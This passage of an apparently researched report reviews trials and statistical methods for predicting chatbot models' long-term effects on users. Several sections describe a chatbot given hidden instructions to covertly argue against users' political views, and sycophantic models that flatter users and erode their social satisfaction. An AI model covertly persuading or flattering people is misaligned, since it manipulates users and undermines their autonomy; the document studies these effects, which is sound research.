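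Surveys use different scales, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If loneliness scores on a four-point scale have an SD of 0.7 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.07 points.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's opinions without openly trying to. They built a platform with many of ChatGPT's features and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary chatbot to get to know it, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

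The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The 1,106 people in the control group kept the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

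That survey was completed by 2,566 people. The covert chatbot had moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to about 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the overt conversation.

One reason for the gap is that many people never encountered the covert arguments. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to do so, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and economic topic suggestions to the platform for all three groups, and the share reached 60% by the end. Even so, the covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. A company would face the same difficulty when testing a candidate that differs from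 the current model on a single subject. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms.

Rarity explains only part of the gap, though. The covert instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instructions affected people only through those conversations, the average effect on people who had one because of the instructions was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 SD. If the covert arguments had persuaded those people as much as the overt conversation did, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 SD rather than 0.034 SD.

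The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation. The survey also measured the overt effect within minutes, before it could fade. In an earlier test on the same platform, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 SD, and the effect had fallen to 0.101 SD three weeks later. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 SD after three weeks, six times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted.

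The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict whose chats would offer the most openings for persuasion. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not change more. Seven weekly surveys also showed no clear sign of an effect building up. This is some evidence against a large delayed effect, although two brief arguments in eight weeks is still little exposure.

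The trial was barely large enough to detect an effect of this size. The covert estimate has a standard error of 0.018 SD, so by the usual power formula a two-sided test had 80% power only for effects of at least 2.8 × 0.018 = 0.05 SD. Reliably detecting 0.034 SD would take (0.05 / 0.034)² ≈ 2.2 times as many people, or about 5,600 completed surveys. Velez and colleagues had planned a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction, and the result was significant (p = 0.025). The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate.

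The researchers adjusted for six measures of each person's views from surveys taken before the covert phase, which improved the estimate's precision as much as recruiting four or five times as many people would have. Comparing only the groups' final averages would have given a standard error of about 0.04 SD.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and earned $100 for completing the study. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled,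 981 finished. Surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of someone's life.

The current abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. The March 2025 version reported some differences, including worse outcomes with text than with voice, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the assignment itself changed how long people used it, with the voice groups choosing to spend more time. Suppose a typical person would use the voice version for ten minutes a day but the text version for only five. Comparing ten-minute users in both groups then compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look harmful even if it has no effect.

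The lack of significant effects doesn't show that the versions were equally good for people. With 981 people split three ways, a simple comparison of two groups has a standard error of about 0.08 SD and can reliably detect only effects of 0.22 SD or more. Adjusting for people's first survey answers would lower both figures considerably, but the trial could still have missed an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found. The researchers also excluded people for behaviour during the trial, such as sending too few messages or not using voice or text as assigned. If one version made people more likely to break these rules, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

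The finding that attracted the most attention was that heavy use correlated with worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot people had. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't show which caused the other, because someone might lose a friend in the second week and then use the chatbot more. Researchers would have to randomise the amount of use to find out whether it affects outcomes, for instance by asking some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

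The trial also had no control group that didn't use a chatbot. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but this could be due to the time of year or to people with extreme initial scores drifting back towards their usual level.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, applied automated classifiers to about 400,000 conversations from ordinary use and found that most signs of emotional engagement were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, emotional content was more common in text. The two analyses counted it differently, one by conversation and the other by message, but a likely reason for the contrast is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, and participants in the trial couldn't choose.

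Assigning topics can also lead people to have many more conversations of one kind than they would in ordinary use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine-group design. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics, compared with 9.6% among those who could talk about anything. An effect found in the first group might be much weaker among people who choose their own topics.

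### Comparing versions on well-being and dependence

Two later trials are more directly relevant to choosing between model candidates. In the UK trial, Kirk and colleagues tested five versions of Llama 3.1 that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. People became most attached to a moderately warm version, while the warmest put some people off. A company that tested only a very warm candidate could therefore underestimate how much a milder one would increase attachment.

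Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended and raised their interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out large average benefits or harms within a month.

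Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 other people had a single conversation and returned a month later. One conversation with a relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. Comparing the two trials suggests that a one-session test could miss this kind of dependence, but this comparison is weaker than those within each trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

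*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effects of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm.

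By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), but they did not spend less time with others. The evidence of harm is only suggestive, because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the four primary outcomes, including how well people felt others understood them, showed no significant difference.

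In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company choosing by user preference would have picked the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version, and the increase was steeper than with the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite for warmth, with people feeling less understood as the weeks passed, so flattery may hold its appeal longer than warmth.

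### Two weeks without AI

In another kind of panel trial, people stop using chatbots. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

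Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from a chatbot. The study found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working.

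The result is plausible but tentative. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Repeated surveys made the trial more precise than planned, but a significant result from a test with limited power still tends to overstate the effect. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which could have affected how they described their social lives. Fewer people finished in the control group, perhaps because the bonus for staying off AI was $5.71 there and $80 in the 14-day group. Reweighting the data to account for dropout gave similar estimates.

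In this trial, the effect of stopping didn't depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day, but it was larger among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer. This also casts some doubt on the idea that heavy daily use makes people lonely, because if it did, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping.

The effect of access to AI also depends on the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool built to support students' well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students who had the tool.

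A deactivation trial, which compares people who stop using AI with people who keep using it, can reveal harms that two candidates share. If candidates A and B each raise loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with having no AI, an A/B test between them would miss that harm because it is the same in both groups. But a deactivation trial that covers only the current model can't show whether a new one would be better or worse.

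Separate deactivation trials for each candidate would be an inefficient way to compare them. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, so the difference between two such trials would have a standard error of 0.064 SD. The company could reliably detect only differences of 0.18 SD or more, almost twice the effect of giving up AI. It would do better to assign people to A, B or no chatbot within one trial, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their versions.

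### Panels compared with tests on live traffic

Surveys can reveal reactions that usage data misses. In the covert persuasion trial, the covert group sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the platform as much. Yet its members rated the platform 0.12 SD more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues paid people $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, so someone who disliked the chatbot had a reason to stay. A panel that pays people to use a product can't measure retention, which a test on live traffic measures well.

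Self-reports aren't always reliable. In the follow-up to the deactivation trial, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in time on ChatGPT. The records cover a smaller sample and only one chatbot, but the mismatch is a reason to check answers against behaviour. Kirk and colleagues did this by letting participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, which took extra time. The 44% who did had also reported much more sadness about conversations ending, which suggests that their answers had some basis in how they felt.

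Some differences between versions may affect people without their noticing. In a six-week trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that the chatbot's level of empathy did not consistently change how participants rated it. The researchers suggest that participants may still have benefited from the more empathetic versions. If so, a company would have to measure how much people exercised as well as what they thought of the chatbot.

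Dropout varied widely between trials.

| Trial | Length | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 8 weeks | 81% in every group |
| OpenAI and MIT | 4 weeks | 39% |
| Relationship-seeking versions | 4 weeks | 89% |
| Sycophantic versions | 3 weeks | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Deactivation | 2 weeks | 86% off AI for 14 days, 74% in the control group |

The covert trial lasted longest but kept most of its participants, so heavy dropout isn't inevitable. The remedies for dropout in live tests also apply to panels.

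Size is harder to fix because participants are paid. A participant in the covert trial could earn about $56 over the eight weeks, and at that rate a panel with two arms of 400,000 people would cost about $45 million. Panels are therefore poorly suited to studying rare harms. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI has estimated, a panel of 3,160 people would include about two of them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) similarly notes that emotional use of the chatbot is concentrated in such a small group that averages may not show its effects.

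Participants in these trials know that they are in a study. Velez and colleagues told people before they enrolled that they might encounter persuasive information, and set up alerts for unsafe conversations. This makes it easier to justify testing a deliberately manipulative or flattering model on a panel than on product users who have agreed only to the terms of service. But the warning may also have made participants more guarded than ordinary users.

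A company could get some of the advantages of both methods by recruiting a panel from its own users. It would ask for consent and give people the first survey before assigning them to arms, so that the candidate couldn't influence who joined. With 5,000 people per arm and a correlation of 0.8 between first and final answers, the standard error would be about 0.012 SD, small enough to detect an effect of 0.034 SD with 80% power if everyone answers the final survey. The company would pay people for answering surveys but not for using the chatbot, so it could also record whether they kept coming back.

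## Predicting long-term effects from short tests

A chatbot company that can't wait for 90-day retention before each decision can run a two-week test and predict the long-term effect from the results. The simplest prediction uses an autosurrogate, which is the short-term effect on the same metric the company wants to predict in the long term. If a candidate raises daily users by 0.5% over two weeks, the company predicts a lasting gain of 0.5%, or multiplies the 0.5% by a factor estimated from earlier tests.

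Some outcomes, such as 90-day retention, take too long to measure in a 14-day test. The company has to predict them from earlier behavior, such as how often people use the chatbot in their first two weeks.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several short-term measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is the short test, which records each user's arm, short-term measurements S and earlier characteristics X. The second is a set of past users for whom the company knows S, X and the long-term outcome Y. These past users need not have taken part in any experiment. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome among past users with given values of S and X:

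μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The company estimates the long-term effect in three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts Y from S and X among past users.
2. Use the model to predict Y for every user in the short test.
3. Subtract the control arm's average prediction from the treatment arm's.

If the model is linear, the company can multiply the effect on each short-term measurement by its coefficient and add up the results. Suppose that among past users, each extra active day in the first two weeks is associated with 2 more points of 90-day retention, and each extra kind of task with 3 more points. If a candidate adds 0.10 active days and 0.05 kinds of task, the predicted gain in retention is 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.35 points.

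The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. One is that nothing related to the outcome, apart from the characteristics in X, influences who gets the candidate. Random assignment ensures this.

The surrogacy assumption is much harder to satisfy. People with the same S and X must have the same long-term outcomes in both the treatment and control arms. This fails if the candidate affects retention in a way that the short-term measurements miss, or if a hidden trait affects both early use and retention. Suppose a candidate gets people with little free time to use the chatbot on 10 of the first 14 days, while control users reach 10 days only if they have plenty of free time. Control users who reached 10 days are then more likely to still be using the chatbot in month three than treated users who did the same.

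The last assumption, comparability, is that early measurements relate to later outcomes in the same way for past users as for users in the new test. It can fail if a company fits its model to last year's subscribers and this year's are less committed.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results for participants in Riverside and predicted them with data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records were enough to closely estimate the programme's measured effect over nine years. The standard error for mean employment was 35% smaller than with direct measurement, which would need about 2.4 times as many participants to match that precision.

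This is encouraging, but the other three sites had run the same kind of programme. Athey and colleagues recognise that people may doubt surrogacy in any single application. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies of similar programmes.

### How a prediction gets the sign wrong

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a short-term measurement moves in the opposite direction to the long-term effect. Suppose a candidate model that flatters users adds 0.3 active days in the first two weeks. Using the coefficient of 2 from past users, the company predicts that 90-day retention will rise by 0.6 points.

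Much of that coefficient may reflect differences between people, since those with more free time both use the chatbot more and stay longer. If an extra active day caused by a new model adds only 0.5 points, the extra use is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. If bad advice also drives away 0.5% of users after the test ends, the true effect is 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35 points.

The company would probably feel confident in its wrong answer. With 100,000 users per arm and a standard deviation of 4 active days, the 95% interval around the prediction runs from 0.53 to 0.67 points. If the company measured 90-day retention directly and its estimate equaled the true effect, the interval would run from −0.78 to +0.08. The index looks far more precise because it replaces each person's yes-or-no outcome with a prediction that varies much less. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals leave out the risk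 of confounding, meaning hidden traits that affect both the short-term and long-term measurements, and that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can badly damage trust in the method.

The predicted effect can have the wrong sign even if the whole effect passes through early use. Suppose half of users are heavy users, who nearly all return whatever happens, and half are light users, for whom each additional active day raises retention by 4 points. A candidate adds one active day for heavy users and removes half a day for light users. Average use rises by 0.25 days, so a company applying the coefficient of 2 predicts a gain of 0.5 points. But heavy users' retention stays the same and light users' falls by 2 points, an average loss of 1 point. The company could avoid this error by fitting separate coefficients for heavy and light users, but no choice of coefficients would correct the prediction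 in the flattery example if nothing in the first two weeks revealed the bad advice.

### Netflix's check on 200 tests

The largest published check of short-term predictions comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 1,098 test arms from experiments on personalisation algorithms. For each arm, they compared the effect measured over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14. The long-term outcome was a metric averaged over all 63 days, and the predictors were the same metric's values on each of the first 14:

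predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

This is an autosurrogate with a separate weight for each day. The team estimated the weights from the same users before the test and, separately, from users in a similar test, and the results matched closely.

The 14-day predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day measurement about 95% of the time. Of the arms with a significant predicted gain, 79% also had a significant gain at 63 days (precision). The predictions picked out 65% of all the arms that had a significant gain at 63 days (recall). If Netflix had launched every arm with a significant predicted gain, it would have launched none that were significantly harmful at 63 days.

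Agreement can be this high while a third of winners go unnoticed, because most arms aren't winners. If 100 of 1,000 arms have a significant gain at 63 days, a company with 65% recall finds 65 of them and misses 35. With 79% precision, it launches 82 arms in all, including 17 that were not 63-day winners. Its decisions therefore disagree with the 63-day results on 52 arms and agree on about 95%. A company that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day results on 90% of these arms.

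Zhang and colleagues argue that running more tests can make up for missing some winners. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many winners, and two-week tests could raise its capacity by up to 300%. This assumes that the company has plenty of further ideas that are as good as the current ones and cheap to test. That may be true of ranking algorithms, but a chatbot company can't easily train 53% more model candidates, so it loses more when it rejects a good one.

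The results may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day outcome period, so the team was partly predicting something it had already measured. Both estimates also came from the same users, so an arm that happened to get unusually keen users would look good in both. A company predicting retention in month three would also use the same users for both estimates, but its outcome wouldn't include the days it had already measured.

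Still, the workshop participants broadly agreed that a simple autosurrogate is often a hard benchmark to beat, though they mostly judged it by whether it led to the same decision rather than by the size of its errors. They expected it to do worse when the outcome is rare, when engagement and revenue move in different directions, or when a product changes radically. They were also sceptical of elaborate indices, because managers want to know why a prediction changed.

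### Predictions from ordinary usage data

Goli and colleagues compared the results of Pandora's long randomized advertising experiment with estimates from observational methods, which look for causes in ordinary usage data. These methods included following the same listeners over time, adjusting for many characteristics, and looking for variation in advertising that might be as good as random. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the observational estimates of long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

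The comparison was about the effect of ads on listening, not the link between early and later listening, so it didn't test surrogate indices directly. But anyone building an index from ordinary usage data also has to separate causes from differences between people. If Pandora's researchers couldn't do this reliably with rich data on millions of listeners, a chatbot company should be cautious about coefficients like the 2 points per active day.

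A biased index can still lead to good decisions. If it doubles every effect but keeps the sign, a company that launches any positive change will make the right choice. The same index would mislead a company that has to weigh the gain against a model's running costs. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on their observational indices correlated strongly with long-term effects in A/B tests, but Sigerson and colleagues note that most such checks involve too few long tests to detect serious failures.

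### Treatments that continue after the test

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard surrogate index was designed for treatments that end, such as a job-training programme. It estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stops when the test does. People keep using a new chatbot model after the test, so the index estimates the model's long-term effect only if that further exposure makes no difference.

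Suppose control users are active 4.0 days a week. Each week, a candidate directly adds 0.1 active days, and 80% of the previous week's gain carries over. The effect is 0.1 days in week 1 and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 days in week 2. If users keep the candidate, the effect reaches 0.45 days by week 10. If they lose it after week 2, the effect falls to 0.03 days by week 10. A company deciding whether to launch the candidate permanently needs the 0.45-day figure.

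Huang and colleagues estimate long-term effects by using the test data to learn, separately for each arm, how behaviour in one week predicts behaviour in the next. They then predict the first week after the test, use that prediction to predict the second week, and so on. The method assumes that the weekly relation stays the same and that the measurements capture everything about the past that matters for the future.

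The team tested the method on two long experiments in the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. One followed about 1.3 million users for 7 weeks after WeChat added shortcuts to recently used mini-programs. With only two weeks of data, the method predicted a week-7 effect about 5% larger than the actual one. Assuming that the average effect so far would continue gave too low an estimate.

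The other experiment tested displaying hot topics in the search box and followed 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. The effect fluctuated for the first seven weeks, then declined steadily, and WeChat decided not to launch the change. With 8 to 10 weeks of data, the method predicted the decline, while simple extrapolation did not.

Across both experiments, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with the simpler approaches. But its individual predictions were noisy, because an error in one week carries into all later weeks. Mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, was worse than for simple extrapolation in five of the six main comparisons. With 8 weeks of data in the longer experiment, average bias fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but mean squared error rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The method is therefore more useful for warning that an effect may soon change than for predicting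 its exact size. Eight weeks is longer than most companies' tests, so the longer experiment is weak evidence that two weeks would be enough.

### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many long tests doesn't need to rely on differences between users. It can collect the short-term and long-term effects from each test and see how well the short-term effects predict the long-term ones. Most workshop participants preferred this approach where enough tests exist, but the obvious way to do it gives misleading results.

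Regressing estimated long-term effects on estimated short-term ones can mislead, because the same chance differences between arms affect both estimates. If the treatment arm happens to get more people with free time, both early use and 90-day retention will look better. Because of this correlated measurement error, the two estimates would rise and fall together even across tests with no real effects. A company can see this by repeatedly assigning its users at random to fake arms and plotting the two estimated effects against each other.

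Let V be the variance of true effects on active days across tests, and N the variance of the noise in each estimate. If a caused active day is worth 0.5 points of retention, while the relation between people is 2 points per day, the regression gives

slope = (0.5V + 2N) / (V + N)

When V and N are equal, the slope is 1.25, two and a half times the true value. Adding more tests of the same size only makes this wrong answer more precise. Making each test four times as large cuts N to a quarter and brings the slope down to 0.8.

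Splitting each test solves the problem without extra users. The company randomly divides the people in each test into halves A and B, each with its own treatment and control users. The true effects are the same in both halves on average, but the luck is independent. It can then compare the short-term effect in half A with the long-term effect in half B. The noise no longer creates a false relation, but it still flattens the slope, which in this example would be only 0.17. To correct for that, the company divides the covariance between A's short-term and B's long-term effects by the covariance between the two halves' short-term effects:

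slope = Cov(S_A, Y_B) / Cov(S_A, S_B) = 0.5V / V = 0.5

This works only with a reasonable number of long tests whose real effects differ. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many tests as the index has measurements, and many organisations have too few. Since companies tend to stop bad tests early, they also have little evidence on how well an index predicts large losses.

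### Comparing launch rules

A company may care less about the exact slope than about which launch rule brings the best results. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared rules on 123 past A/B tests at Netflix. For each rule, they asked how much the company's main business metric (its "north star") would have risen if the rule had decided every test.

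Adding up the measured gains of each rule's winners can favour the wrong rule because of the winner's curse and correlated measurement error. In the team's simulations, a bad proxy looked better than a good one when tests were small. Netflix avoided this with a form of cross-fitting. It split each test's users into several parts, applied the rule to all but one part to choose an arm, and measured that arm's north-star result in the part left out.

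The existing rule launched the arm with the largest significant gain in a proxy metric. One alternative used a newer proxy, built from past experiments. Another chose the arm with the largest gain in the newer proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant gain. On the raw figures, this rule looked far better than using the newer proxy alone, but the two were similar after the data were split.

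Netflix estimated that the either-or rule would have raised total gains by 33% over the existing one, and adopted it. The evidence is moderate, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and the team had tried several other rules, so the 33% may be somewhat too high. The decision was still reasonable because switching took little effort.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers what to do when a test measures both a proxy and the north star, but the north star is too noisy to rely on alone. The rule combines the two estimated effects:

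blended effect = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star)

The best value of a, the proxy's weight, depends on how closely true effects on the two metrics are related and how precisely the test measures each. As the test grows, the north-star estimate becomes more reliable and a should fall. In a Netflix programme with 15 tests and 50 arms, the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. For tests with fewer than about 2 million users per arm, the best rule used clicks alone. Plays got 48% of the weight at 5 million users per arm, the median size, and about 90% at 25 million.

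These weights can change a decision. Suppose a candidate raises clicks by 1 unit and lowers plays by half a unit. With weights of 52% and 48%, the blended effect is +0.28, and the company launches the candidate if that effect is significant. With weights of 10% and 90%, the effect is −0.35. Relying on a proxy alone can become riskier in a larger test, which detects small proxy gains more reliably. In Chou's simulations, larger tests were more likely to lead to launches of changes that improved the proxy but did nothing for the north star.

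Data on plays is available during the test, so this study doesn't show how to predict an outcome that arrives months later. For a chatbot company, blending would be most useful partway through a long test, when some users have reached day 90 but most haven't.

### Predicting the effects of a new language model

Most of this evidence comes from companies that change one part of a recommender or search engine at a time and have run many similar tests. A chatbot company has fewer past tests to learn from. If it releases a model every month and follows every release for three months, it will have 12 long tests after a little over a year. Twelve tests might be enough to build an index from two or three measurements, but not from 20.

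The tests may not resemble each other either. The workshop participants generally found that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on, and that one built on notification changes could be very misleading for ranking changes. A new language model can differ from the last in accuracy, warmth, speed and willingness to disagree all at once. An extra active day may predict lasting use if people came back because the model solved a problem, but much less so if they came back because it flattered them. The company could add measurements that distinguish these reasons, such as the rate of sycophantic replies, and use its long tests to learn whether those measurements predict retention better than early use alone.

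A good predictor can stop working once a company tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60 as it did before. Training a chatbot to end each conversation with a promise of something for tomorrow could break the link between next-day return and lasting use in the same way.

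The winner's curse can cause a milder version of this problem even if nobody trains on the metric. Suppose candidates' true long-term effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the index's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to the true effects. If the company picks the best of ten candidates by the index, the winner's predicted gain will average about 0.44 points, but its true gain will average only about 0.22. This gap grows as the company screens more candidates, and a larger test wouldn't shrink it because the errors come from what the index fails to measure, not from having too few users.

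For these reasons, a company should trust a short test most when the candidate is a modest update of a familiar kind and the team hasn't used the predictor in training, and least when the candidate changes the model's character.

### Simulated users

Some companies hope to avoid the wait by using language models to simulate users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper from Spotify, treats a simulated response as a surrogate for a human one. A company first collects both kinds of response to the same versions, fits a model that converts simulated responses into human ones, and then applies that model to new simulated responses. This relies on the usual surrogate assumptions that the simulated response captures the whole effect of the change on people and that the conversion still holds for the new change.

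The team tried this on 417 old headline experiments from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. Among real visitors, questions lowered the share who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, estimated the click rate for each headline. Its raw estimates implied a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect.

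After the team converted the answers with two flexible statistical models, the estimates were 0.079 and 0.072 points, or 68% and 62% of the human figure. Neither difference from the human figure was statistically significant, but the test wasn't precise enough to show whether the gap was real. A stronger model might do better, though predicting clicks on a headline is much easier than predicting how months with a chatbot will change someone's habits.

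Persson and colleagues explain that a company needs two layers of surrogate assumptions to predict long-term outcomes from simulated responses. The simulated responses have to predict what people do in the short term, and that short-term behavior has to predict what they do months later. Errors at the two stages can multiply. If each stage overstates the effect by 30%, the final prediction is 69% too high.

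A language model that simulates users may also rate a chatbot's replies highly for features the chatbot was trained to produce, such as confident wording, whether or not those features help people. Simulated users could still help find obvious faults before a live test. They are least reliable for new kinds of change, where past human data offers little guidance and a company would most like to save time.

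### Which long tests to keep

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments. Even a few are valuable, because checking an existing prediction takes much less data than learning a new index. The company makes its prediction on day 14, keeps the two arms apart until day 90, and compares the prediction with what happened. A long test also gives the company all the data it needs to check surrogacy by seeing whether people with the same early behaviour have different outcomes in the two arms.

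The choice of tests matters as much as the number of tests. If the company follows only its most promising candidates, it will learn little about how often its short tests reject good ones. It could choose at random which candidates to follow, and keep a small group of users on some rejected candidates that passed its safety limits.

A few successes are only limited evidence that a surrogate is reliable. If it gets the sign of the long-term effect right in all of 12 long tests, the true share of wrong signs could still be as high as 22%, even if the 12 were a random sample of the company's candidates. The tests would also cover only last year's candidates, so the company would have to keep adding new long tests as its models and users change.
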